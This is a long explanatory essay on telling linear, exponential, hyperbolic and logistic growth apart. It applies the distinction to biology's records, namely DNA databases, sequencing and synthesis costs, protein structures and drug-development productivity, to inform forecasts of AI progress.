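# Is technological progress accelerating, and are we early on the curve? The case of biology and its use in AI forecasting

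## The shapes a record of progress can take

Technology forecasters usually start with a record of yearly measurements, fit a curve to it and extend the curve into the future. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 such studies. They found that growth curves remain a popular tool and warned that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

Biology has such a record in GenBank, the public American database of DNA sequences, whose size biologists count in bases, the chemical letters of DNA. In the yearly table that GenBank (2002) published, the database holds 680,338 bases in 1982 and 15.8 billion in 2001. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs it, has kept counting: NCBI's *GenBank release 243* (2021) gives 14.03 trillion bases for May 2021. For October 2026 the four categories of records in NCBI's *Introducing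 the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026) add up to about 65.4 trillion. (The headline total in that announcement is 60.07 trillion, which does not match its parts.)

Two people can agree on every figure so far in that rising line and still disagree about which curve the figures belong to. One might expect the line to keep doubling every two or three years, as it has since 2021, while the other expects it to flatten because nothing doubles for ever.

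The same disagreement appears in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), where the second view has become a slogan, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves). Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that the slogan is true but objects that it gives no date, so a trend that must eventually bend may continue past the year in which someone analyses it.

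### Slope, growth rate and curvature

If y is the level of the thing measured, its slope, y', is the absolute gain per year, and its growth rate, y'/y, is that gain as a share of the present level. During 1992 GenBank grew from 71.9 million bases to 101.0 million, so its slope was about 29 million bases a year and its growth rate was 40%. During 1997 its slope was 508 million bases a year and its growth rate was 78%.

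A record is positively curved when its slope rises over time, but whether it looks that way depends on the vertical axis. Equal distances stand for equal amounts on an ordinary scale and for equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a curve on a logarithmic scale equals the growth rate (the derivative of ln y is y'/y). A record therefore curves upward on a logarithmic scale only if its growth rate is rising, which is a much stronger condition than a rising slope.

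### Linear and exponential growth

A linear record gains the same amount every year:

y = a + b·t

The slope stays at b, and the growth rate, b/y, shrinks as the level y rises. Fixed capacity produces this shape, as when ten technicians each sequence the same number of bases every year.

An exponential record has a constant growth rate r:

y' = r·y, which gives y = y₀·e^(r·t)

In exponential growth, the level rises at a constant rate r and doubles every 0.693/r years, so at 10% a year it doubles every 6.9 years. What already exists produces the growth. In *News just in* (2026), a post on population growth, the mathematician Sarah Hart uses the standard example of bacteria with unlimited nutrients, where one bacterium becomes two, then four, then eight. Each bacterium divides at the same pace however many others there are, so the growth rate does not change.

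Choosing the wrong one of these two curves hampered GenBank from its first years. Burks, Cinkosky and Gilna recall in *Decades of Nonlinearity* that the few projections on record up to 1981 generally assumed linear growth. At the average rate for 1975 to 1977, 25,000 bases a year, biologists would have accumulated fewer than 300,000 bases by 1986. The funding agencies planned for that rate, and GenBank opened in 1982 with a handful of people who were to search the journals and enter every sequence.

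An exponential curve drawn from the same three years, with a yearly increase of 64%, is 15 times higher by 1986, or at most about 4.5 million bases. GenBank's yearly table lists 9.6 million. Both curves were too low, and the project entered what Burks and colleagues call a crisis. Sequencing methods a hundred times faster than the old ones had arrived in the mid-1970s, and three years of data were too few to show how much sequencing laboratories would do with them.

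### Hyperbolic growth

When the growth rate itself rises, growth is super-exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) sets out the model alongside the exponential and the S-curve. In its simplest form the equation is y' = a·y^(1+δ), where δ measures the strength of a positive feedback: the higher the level, the higher the growth rate. With δ = 0 the curve is an ordinary exponential. With δ = 1 it is the standard hyperbolic curve:

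y' = a·y², which gives y = 1/(a·(T − t))

The date T depends on a and on the starting level. As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and the level goes to infinity. If T is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit within the 100 years. By contrast, an exponential has a finite value at every date, however fast it grows.

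The best-known example is world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of estimates and predicted in *Science* that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The mechanism is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people, so a larger population grows faster. According to Hart, the population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion and 48 years to reach 4 billion, in 1974.

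The choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained this to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and pointed out that von Foerster's paper had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the hyperbolic pattern for the years 1700 to 2000 by checking 1/y, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T if a curve is hyperbolic. For world population, that line reaches zero in 2030.

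But the feedback had already weakened. On a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026, the population would have doubled again within 26 years of 1974, half the time remaining. It took 48 years, as long as the previous doubling. People had begun to choose smaller families, and by Hart's figures the average number of children per woman has fallen from five to 2.2. Current estimates put the population's peak at 10.3 billion, late this century.

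*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) treats T as a sign that the trend must break well before that date, so T should not be read as a forecast that anything becomes infinite. The same paper calculates that a fit to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973 would have put an "economic doomsday" in July 2005. A hyperbola can describe centuries of data well, but it must stop doing so by T at the latest.

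### The logistic curve

An S-curve speeds up at first and then slows towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve:

y' = k·y·(1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls the factor in brackets the damping term. While y is tiny compared with L, the damping term is close to 1 and the equation is almost y' = k·y, an exponential. As y nears L, the term shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. Epidemics work roughly like this. Each infected person infects others, until most of the people they meet have already had the disease.

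If the ceiling L is 100 and k is 10% a year, the solution of the equation, y = L/(1 + e^(−k·(t − t₀))), gives y at any time t. The slope is greatest at the inflection point, t₀.

| Level | Years before (−) or after (+) the inflection point | Growth rate per year | Slope per year | Doublings left below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −46 | 9.9% | 0.099 | 6.6 |
| 10 | −22 | 9% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
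| 25 | −11 | 7.5% | 1.875 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 5% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 75 | +11 | 2.5% | 1.875 | 0.4 |
| 90 | +22 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.15 |

(The curve never quite touches its ceiling, so the last column slightly overstates what remains.)

### Why "steep" does not mean "early"

A technology on the steep part of a logistic curve has most of its doublings behind it, though the phrase "on the steep part of the curve" suggests that most of the progress is still to come. Yearly gains are largest at level 50, where the growth rate has fallen to half its starting value and less than one further doubling remains. Early on the curve, at level 1, more than six doublings lie ahead, but the yearly gain is only a tenth of a unit, which few people would notice.

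No one can tell from the yearly gain alone whether they are before or after the middle of the curve. The gain is 0.9 at both level 10 and level 90, although the level can still rise by nine times its current value in the first case and by only about a ninth in the second. The growth rate distinguishes the two, at 9% and 1%, but only if we know what that rate was at the start.

The optimist still has a case. At the inflection point, half of the total gain (50 units out of 100) is still to come, and progress is fastest in the years around that point. This is a good position if what matters is the absolute amount gained, such as years of life or patients cured, but anyone extrapolating doublings has at most one left.

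These exact figures apply to the logistic curve, but other S-curves are lopsided. The Gompertz curve, which Sandberg and colleagues also discuss, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling. That leaves 1.4 doublings to go, and a more lopsided curve can leave more. A forecaster who claims that a technology is progressing steeply but is still early on its curve needs either such a lopsided curve or no foreseeable ceiling.

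"The steep part" has no meaning for an exponential curve with no ceiling, because every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of equal length. On an ordinary scale, the curve seems to lie flat for a long time and then turn sharply upward, but the position of the turn depends on the choice of axis. For a curve that grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year, making the top of the axis a hundred times lower moves the apparent turn 46 years earlier.

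### What "accelerating" can mean

Either person looking at the GenBank line could say that progress is accelerating, or deny it, without disagreeing with the other about the facts, because "accelerating" can mean that the slope is rising or that the growth rate is rising. The four curves differ in which of these rises.

| Curve | Slope | Growth rate | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
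|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | falls | straight | bends downward |
| Exponential | rises | constant | curves upward | straight |
| Hyperbolic | rises | rises | curves upward | curves upward |
| Logistic | rises, then falls | falls throughout | curves upward, then downward | bends downward from the start |

The first half of a logistic curve looks like runaway growth on an ordinary scale, but it bends downward on a logarithmic scale because the damping term lowers the growth rate from the start. The bend is slight at first. In the worked example, the growth rate falls only from 9.9% to 9% over 24 years, a change that the scatter in most real measurements would hide.

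The accumulation of DNA sequence in GenBank has accelerated when measured by slope but slowed when measured by growth rate. GenBank added 4.7 billion bases in 2001 and has added about 9.5 trillion a year since May 2021, so its slope has risen about two-thousandfold. Its growth rate averaged 70% a year from 1982 to 2001 and 33% a year from May 2021 to October 2026.

Even that conclusion depends on which data one counts. Most of the recent total is whole-genome shotgun data, which are genomes that laboratories sequence in fragments. Growth in what NCBI calls traditional records, which exclude the bulk categories, has been 57% a year since 2021.

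World population growth also looks steady by one measure and accelerating by another. Hart rightly describes it as having slowed to "merely exponential" growth, since the last two doublings each took 48 years. But the first added 2 billion people and the second added 4 billion.

A claim of acceleration therefore needs a stated measure and scale before anyone can test it. The two forecasters' remaining disagreement is then about which shape the record follows, where the present lies on the curve if that shape has a ceiling, and how the answers affect predicted dates. Early data are seldom much help in locating the present on a curve with a ceiling. From the same starting level, a target can be decades away on an exponential and a few years away on a hyperbola, while a logistic curve with too low a ceiling never reaches it.

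## Biology's tools and the case for exponential growth

The case that biology is growing exponentially usually starts from its instruments. Not Boring's *I, Exponential*, a popular essay, puts the falling cost of reading a human genome beside computer chips and solar panels. It gives the name "Genome Law" to the observation that this cost halves roughly every year. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

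1. Biology's tools have improved exponentially.
2. Tools set the pace of discovery.
3. Discovery will therefore grow exponentially as well.

Even if tools improve exponentially and determine the pace of progress, the case for exponential growth still assumes that a steady percentage gain in a tool produces a steady percentage gain in knowledge.

### Have the tools improved exponentially?

Costs fall as tools improve, so we measure progress by how much a dollar buys. On a logarithmic scale, an upward bend then always means that improvement is speeding up. The doubling times in this table follow from the figures discussed below it.

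| What is counted | Doubling time | Shape on a logarithmic scale | Last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genomes sequenced per dollar | 20 months (2001–07), 5 months (2007–11), 2.7 years (2011–22) | bends up, then down | May 2022, then sellers' prices |
| Bases of DNA synthesised per dollar | 18 months (1999–2006), 2.9 years (2006–14), no doubling since 2020 | bends down | January 2026 |
| Protein structures found by experiment | 2.1 years (1990–2000), 3.8 years (2000–06), about 9 years (2025) | bends down, nearly straight in recent years | end of 2025 |
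| Neurons recorded at once | about 7 years (1950s to 2011) | straight, then a jump | 2021 |

### Reading DNA

The best record of sequencing costs comes from the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has tracked them since 2001 at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the series, starts at about $95 million for a human genome in September 2001. The cost was still $7.1 million in October 2007, but had dropped to $7,700 by October 2011. The last figure, for May 2022, is $525, as DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* reports. The cost fell about 180,000-fold over the whole period. At the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years, the fall would have been about 1,300-fold.

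Averaged over the whole record, the cost halved every 14 months, which is close to the Genome Law, but no long stretch of the record matches that average. Almost ten of the roughly 17.5 halvings in nearly 21 years fell in the four years after October 2007. In January 2008 the centres switched from reporting costs for the older Sanger method to reporting costs for "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. Once the new machines were established, the cost fell more slowly than it had before they arrived.

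Markov Bio's 2022 essay on biomedical progress therefore starts its own trend line in 2010 and counts only consumables, the chemicals and other supplies that a run uses up. On that measure, the price per billion bases fell from about $100 to about $10 by 2015, hardly moved for five years, and then dropped towards $1. On average the price halved every two years, slightly slower than Moore's law, though here too progress came in bursts.

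Sequencing prices since 2022 are harder to establish. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) republishes the NHGRI series, which still ended in 2022 as of July 2026. Later prices come from companies and laboratories that sell sequencing, and they include different costs. Illumina (2025), a leading maker of sequencing machines, puts the price of a genome at around $200. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center (UMGC) quotes $60 on its newest machine, made by Ultima Genomics, but that covers only the reagents. The centre's internal charge for a full run works out at roughly $100 a genome, excluding sample preparation.

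Ultima announced a $100 genome in May 2022, according to Not Boring, so $60 today would mean a halving time of roughly six years. The two figures may not cover quite the same costs, but the decline is much slower than proponents of the exponential view predicted. Markov Bio expected sequencing to reach $0.10 per billion bases around 2028 or 2029 if the price kept halving every two years. UMGC's figure corresponds to about $0.60, and from there the price would take another five years to reach $0.10 at that rate.

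Progress in sequencing looks stronger when measured by labour instead of money. Rob Carlson, an analyst who began collecting such figures in 2000, reports in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) that the number of bases one person can sequence in a day has recently grown much faster than Moore's law. An earlier Ultima machine can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, and starting a run takes about an hour of human work.

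### Writing DNA

Synthesis means making DNA to order. A biologist types a sequence and receives the molecule. In Carlson's (2022) price table, a whole gene cost $25 per base in 1999, $4 in 2003, $1 in 2006, $0.35 in 2010 and $0.15 in 2014. The price took about twice as long to halve after 2006 as it did before.

Then the price stopped falling. Twist Bioscience charged 9 cents per base for a finished gene of ordinary length in 2020, according to a company filing, *Synthetic biology products*. The price list in Twist's *The Power of Silicon-based DNA Synthesis* still gives 9 cents, and a 2025 review, *DNA storage*, cites the same figure for the whole market. In January 2026 a competitor, Elegen, announced new prices starting at 7 cents for simple linear DNA and 12 cents for cloned genes. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the cost has stayed flat or even risen since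 2020.

Carlson's table does list lower prices, 3 cents a base for 2016 and 2 cents for 2017. Both are well below what Twist charges today, and Carlson warns that companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost them to make, and gone bankrupt. These prices are therefore weak evidence that the cost of making DNA ever fell to 2 cents a base. There is better evidence of progress in length, which list prices miss. Elegen's linear DNA can run to 7,000 bases, whereas Twist's gene fragments stop at 1,800, so customers now get longer molecules for the same 7 cents a base. The short pieces from which companies assemble genes may also be much cheaper than the genes. Carlson has heard prices between a thousandth and a tenth of a cent per base, but finds them difficult to pin down.

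Carlson's explanation for the stall is economic. Each generation of computer chips needed more transistors, so demand for transistors grew as chips improved. But a biologist who has found the right DNA sequence needs only one copy, because cells can make the rest. Demand for synthetic DNA did grow, but the price fell about as fast, so the industry's revenue barely rose in ten years, leaving little money for further improvements. Many people name these curves after Carlson, but he insists that nothing in them requires prices to keep falling.

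Not Boring accepts the general point. American nuclear power generation grew by about 40% a year from 1965 to 1978, then dipped in 1979. Eight more years of growth at the earlier rate would have taken it past the country's total electricity consumption in 2022.

### Protein structures and neurons

A protein's shape largely determines what it can do, and since the 1970s biologists have added the shapes they work out to the Protein Data Bank. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 507 structures in 1990, 13,583 in 2000 and 40,420 in 2006. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* reports 247,287 at the end of 2025. The number of structures grew by an average of 39% a year in the 1990s, 20% a year from 2000 to 2006, and just under 8% in 2025.

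The archive's yearly additions have still grown. wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025) lists 2,624 structures released in 2000, 7,742 in 2010, 13,983 in 2020 and 17,589 in 2025. Structural biology has therefore accelerated only in the same limited sense as GenBank. Its yearly gains are larger than before, but its growth rate is much lower. That rate seems to have stopped falling, and has been 7 to 8% a year since 2021.

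Counting predicted structures makes the total far larger. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and the public AlphaFold Database opened in 2021. The *AlphaFold Database release notes* from EMBL-EBI, part of the European laboratory that hosts the database, list 214.7 million predictions for version 4 and 241.1 million for version 6. The version 6 total is about a thousand times the number of experimental structures.

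On a logarithmic scale, this record rises steeply and then flattens. The first few releases covered most of the protein sequences that biologists had catalogued, and after that the database could grow only as fast as the catalogue. Further progress has to come from predicting something else, such as how proteins fit together. *AlphaFold Database now includes millions of protein complex structures* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the database added 1.7 million pairs of identical proteins, which were the high-confidence predictions from an effort that calculated 30 million complexes. A prediction is weaker evidence than a measurement, so counting predicted and measured structures together would overstate how much biologists know.

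In neuroscience, the usual measure is how many neurons an experimenter can record at once. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2011 that this number had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. This growth was exponential but slow, and at that pace it would have taken most of a century more to reach a million neurons. Jeffrey Demas and colleagues recorded a million neurons in a mouse in 2021, using a light microscope.

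The microscope checked each cell only about twice a second. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the method cannot pick out single impulses as electrodes can. Growth in the number of neurons recorded has sped up sharply if both methods count as "recording a neuron", but otherwise it has continued as before.

Of these records, only the neuron counts stayed close to a straight line on a log scale for decades. Over the long run, all the tools have improved by large multiples, which no linear trend would produce. But their growth rates have varied greatly, and those for sequencing, synthesis and experimental structures are lower now than they were early on.

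### Do tools set the pace of discovery?

Dario Amodei makes the best-known version of this claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, guesses that biology gets about one major discovery a year, often a broad tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. His examples include new kinds of microscope, cheap sequencing and synthesis, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and optogenetics, which lets experimenters make neurons fire by shining light on them. He thinks such tools matter because they let biologists measure or change a living system directly without first untangling all its complexity.

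Nobody has measured that share, and Amodei hedges it with "perhaps" and "arguably". He also uses the word "tool" loosely, since his examples include mRNA vaccines and the germ theory of disease. If every important idea or treatment counts as a tool, it is unsurprising that tools drive progress.

Even if the estimate of one major tool a year is right, it does not by itself support exponential growth, because the rate is constant. If each tool contributes as much as the one before, progress is linear. Exponential growth would require each new tool to multiply what biologists could already do, which is plausible for some tools.

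Single-cell methods are a good example. Biologists copy a cell's RNA (the working transcripts of its active genes) into DNA, which a sequencing machine can read to show what that cell was doing. Earlier methods mashed a tissue together and measured the average across its cells. According to Markov Bio, researchers using one family of single-cell techniques measured 50,000 worm cells in one experiment in 2017, two million mouse cells in 2019 and four million human cells in 2020. Cheap sequencing made this affordable, but it also required new ways to separate and label the cells. Researchers now use the results to compare healthy and diseased tissue cell by cell.

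AlphaFold is another example. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, using half a century of slow experimental work to build a much faster tool for predicting protein structures.

CRISPR fits this pattern less well. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes this as a reason to expect that far more talent, human or artificial, would speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. That may be right, but it is a separate argument from the one about cost curves. If ideas are the scarce input, as they were here, the price of sequencing is little help in predicting when a similar discovery will come.

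There are also tools that became far cheaper without producing the knowledge people hoped for. The human genome sequence helped scientists find thousands of mutations that cause disease, but McCarty argues that biologists' ability to read DNA has grown beyond their ability to understand it. *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, and hundreds of its genes still have no known function. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

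One reason is that genes can compensate for each other's loss. When researchers deleted the important gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. More sequencing would not have helped researchers predict that. Markov Bio, which is enthusiastic about the tools, concludes that basic research has sped up but medicine has not sped up to match, and the number of new drugs per research dollar fell for decades.

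### Why cheaper tools need not mean steadily growing knowledge

Suppose that a study spends s dollars per patient on sequencing at the start, that this cost falls at a constant rate g, and that everything else costs a fixed c dollars per patient. The number of patients the study can afford per dollar is:

1/(c + s·e^(−g·t)) = (1/c) / (1 + (s/c)·e^(−g·t))

This is exactly a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 1/c. An exponential fall in the cost of one tool therefore produces an S-curve in the amount of research a budget can buy. The inflection point comes when sequencing costs as much as everything else combined.

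If c, the cost of recruiting a patient, preparing the sample and analysing the data, is $1,000 (an invented but modest figure), then the fall in sequencing cost from $7.1 million to $7,700 raised the number of patients per million dollars about 800-fold, from 0.14 to 115. A further fall from $525 to $60 raises it by 44%, from 656 to 943. Free sequencing would add only another 57 patients. NHGRI's cost figures omit a good part of c, because they exclude quality control, the assembly of fragments into a genome and the interpretation of the results.

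The same arithmetic applies to time. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells is a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, and McCarty estimates that it takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. If a machine finishes its part in an hour instead of a day, the experiment still takes most of the week.

An optimist can reply that c will fall too. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20, and points out that even a 10% gain in a common method would save American biologists millions of hours a year. If every cost falls exponentially, research per dollar grows exponentially, but in the long run it grows only as fast as the slowest-falling cost declines. For example, testing a designed protein of 1,000 amino acids requires 3,000 bases of DNA, which cost $390 at Twist's list price for genes of that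 length. Better design software can reduce the number of failed attempts, but the DNA for each test will cost the same until synthesis prices fall.

Each additional piece of data may also add less knowledge than the last. If knowledge grows with the logarithm of the data, so that each doubling of the data adds the same amount of knowledge, then exponential growth in data produces only linear growth in knowledge. A less pessimistic assumption is a power law, in which knowledge grows as the data raised to some power b less than 1. Knowledge then still grows exponentially, but at b times the rate of the data. If b is 0.1 and the data double every two years, knowledge would double every 20 years.

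Markov Bio's case for optimism is that biologists have held themselves back by insisting on explanations a person can follow, and that machine-learning models trained on enough data will learn to control cells at a predictable rate without such explanations. If so, the large amount of cheap data now available is worth much more than its results so far suggest. McCarty doubts that the right data exist yet, because most methods measure a few kinds of molecule at a single moment, while a cell's behaviour depends on how thousands of them change over time.

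The tool records show that the ability to read biological material has grown exponentially for decades, though at changing rates, and that the ability to write it grew exponentially until about 2014. They don't show how fast understanding or medicine has advanced, because none of them includes the number of genes whose function biologists have worked out or the number of patients doctors have cured.

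## Drugs, lifespans and the case for an S-curve

Most people want cures and longer lives from biology, and the record on both is the pessimists' best evidence. Pessimists argue that biology holds a limited number of useful discoveries, at least of any one kind, and that researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Each new discovery therefore costs more than the last, until progress slows however much anyone spends. Developing a new drug now costs far more than it did in 1950, and lifespans in rich countries are rising more slowly than before. Pessimists conclude that biology has reached or passed the steepest part of its S-curve.

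Both facts are well supported. But the argument also assumes that as discoveries become more expensive, fewer are made each year, and this has not happened with drugs.

### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist who became a drug-industry analyst, coined the term "Eroom's law" with colleagues in 2012. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because drug research seemed to be getting less productive while computer chips improved. Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, measures productivity as the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves per billion inflation-adjusted dollars that the drug and biotechnology industries spend on research. This number fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, describes the decline as a halving roughly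 every nine years.

By 2010, average spending per new drug had reached $2.17 billion, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. This includes the cost of failures, which make up most of the total because around 90% of the drugs that companies test in people fail.

The count of drugs is a cruder measure because each new active ingredient counts once, so a COVID vaccine that billions of people received counts as much as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. An FDA approval today also isn't equivalent to one in the 1960s. Scannell admits these flaws and would rather count the healthy years that patients gain, but nobody can measure those with any precision. The flaws could change the size of the fall considerably, though it is hard to see how they could account for a factor of a hundred.

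For the S-curve argument, it matters most whether the number of new drugs per research dollar fell because approvals dropped or because spending rose. The FDA approved roughly 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, with no downward trend. Nearly all of the hundredfold fall therefore comes from spending, which must have risen about a hundredfold.

### Why each drug came to cost more

Scannell's 2012 paper named four causes, and he told Lubroth that they are still broadly the right ones for the years up to 2010.

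He called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, and the old ones still work as well as ever but often sell for about a tenth of the branded price once their patents expire. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. A company has little to gain from inventing a slightly better blood-pressure pill, so it turns to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where researchers have been failing for decades.

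Regulators have also become more cautious. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, and regulators added requirements after each later scandal and rarely relaxed them. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public wants. Doctors in the 1950s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been a very productive way to find drugs, but few people would want to go back to it.

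The third cause is the industry's habit of answering problems with more money and staff. Drug companies could afford this because in the early 1960s they earned about twice as much as they spent on research, and returns stayed unusually high until around 2000. Some of the rise in cost per drug may therefore reflect how much money companies had available rather than how hard the science had become. Something similar may be happening in cancer research today. Scannell describes it as a gold rush, in which high American prices have drawn in so many companies that they are developing a large number of drug candidates for a limited set of targets.

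The last cause is misplaced faith in brute force. Companies learned to test huge libraries of chemicals against a single protein, but the tests were often poor guides to what would happen in a patient. Scannell says they lacked "predictive validity", the ability to rank candidate drugs in the order in which they would perform in people. By his calculations, raising the correlation between test results and results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times more candidates. This would explain how the tools of drug discovery could improve so much while their output per dollar fell.

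Good models also tend to fall out of use because they succeed. Researchers used reliable animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find effective drugs. When those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the diseases and their models, and the diseases left to work on were the ones with bad models.

Average productivity can fall this way even if no disease becomes harder to work on. Suppose a billion dollars yields ten drugs for one disease and one drug for another, and companies split their money equally between them. The average is 5.5 drugs per billion. Once the first disease has good generics, nobody will pay for new drugs for it, even though a billion dollars would still yield ten. Companies then move all their money to the second disease, and the average drops to one.

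Companies launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so both records look like finished S-curves. If generics explain the flattening, ideas have not run out. Scannell points out that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that many drug targets remain unused. But where a cheap drug already does most of what a drug can do, patients have little health left to gain, whether or not chemists have more ideas. The supply of diseases that are easy to treat has also shrunk, and Scannell lists the exhaustion of such opportunities among the main explanations for the flattening.

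### The trend since 2010

The fall in drugs per dollar known as Eroom's law ended around 2010, before the law had a name. The number of approvals a year has since roughly doubled. The OECD essay describes a modest upturn in productivity, but in the later interview Scannell says only that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat". If he is right, spending must have roughly doubled too.

Rare diseases account for part of the change. Many of them come from a fault in a single gene, so genetic tests can identify patients with the same fault, and researchers can build laboratory models that behave like those patients. That fits the theory that bad models were a large part of the trouble. Drugs for rare diseases also have fewer eligible patients. If approvals doubled while the number of patients per drug halved, the number of people who could benefit from a year's new drugs would not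 have changed.

*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analysed the 200 largest drug firms and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency had stabilised, but too many drugs still failed in late trials for this to count as a sustained turnaround. It put the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion.

In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which covers only the largest companies, the cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real cost rose by about 50%, since American consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period. At that rate, the cost doubles about every 25 years, compared with every nine under Eroom's law. Samples of the largest companies may also look worse than the industry as a whole, because companies become large after a run of luck that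 seldom lasts.

Deloitte's financial measure, the expected return on research, has varied much more. It fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Those drugs are a real medical advance, but a return that depends so heavily on one class of drug is weak evidence of how easy it is to find the next one.

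### Research productivity in medicine and elsewhere

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) make the best-known general version of the pessimists' case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat progress as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the output of each one. In every field they examined, the effective number of researchers rose while output per researcher fell.

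"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses two measures of output for medicine. The first is the FDA's count of new drugs, by which research productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. This fall is gentler than Eroom's law, partly because the period leaves out the 1950s and 1960s and includes the years of recovery. The second is the number of years of life saved as death rates from a disease fell, compared with the number of research publications on that disease. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with about eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was about one.

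In the cancer figures, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined, as one would expect of a field that first learns how to make progress and then uses up the easy gains. This is closer to an S-curve than anything in Eroom's law. But deaths from cancer also depend on smoking and screening. The number of trials can also grow because researchers are testing small variations on existing treatments, so the measure can't distinguish a shortage of good ideas from a surplus of minor trials.

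Computer chips are evidence against treating falling research productivity as a sign of an approaching ceiling. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in their sense therefore fell more than 18-fold, but the industry kept hiring researchers and sustained one of the longest runs of exponential growth in the history of technology.

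Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that there is no obvious reason to make steady exponential growth per researcher the benchmark. For chips, Bloom and colleagues count percentage growth as the output. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density about a millionfold, so if one counts the extra transistors instead, each researcher's yearly output rose more than 50,000-fold. For drugs, they count the number of new drugs. If they had used percentage growth there too, the decline would be steeper, because 25 new drugs add 10% to a stock of 250 but less than 2% to a stock of 1,500. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore relative to the chosen unit, much like the claim that progress is accelerating.

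### One fall in productivity, several curves

The number of drugs approved in a year is drugs per dollar multiplied by dollars. Its growth rate is therefore the growth rate of productivity plus the growth rate of spending. A hundredfold fall over 60 years is a decline of about 7.7% a year, and what follows from it depends entirely on what spending does. (All the rates here are continuous ones.)

| Growth in research spending per year | Drugs approved per year | Total number of drugs |
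|---|---|---|
| 0% | falls 7.7% a year | flattens, with about 13 years' worth of approvals still to come |
| 4% | falls 3.7% a year | flattens, with about 27 years' worth still to come |
| 7.7% | constant | rises in a straight line |
| 10% | rises 2.3% a year | curves upward without limit |

Eroom's law is the same in all four rows, but only the first two look like the later part of an S-curve. The actual history up to 2010 is close to the third row, where approvals held steady and the total number of drugs rose roughly in a straight line.

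The rate of drug approvals has doubled since 2010. The slope of an S-curve should not double after its inflection point, so by this measure drug development had not passed its steepest part by then. In 2010, one could fairly read six decades of steady approvals as the long stretch of a slow S-curve where the slope hardly changes, but that reading is harder to defend now. It is unclear whether the same conclusion holds if one counts patients helped instead of drugs.

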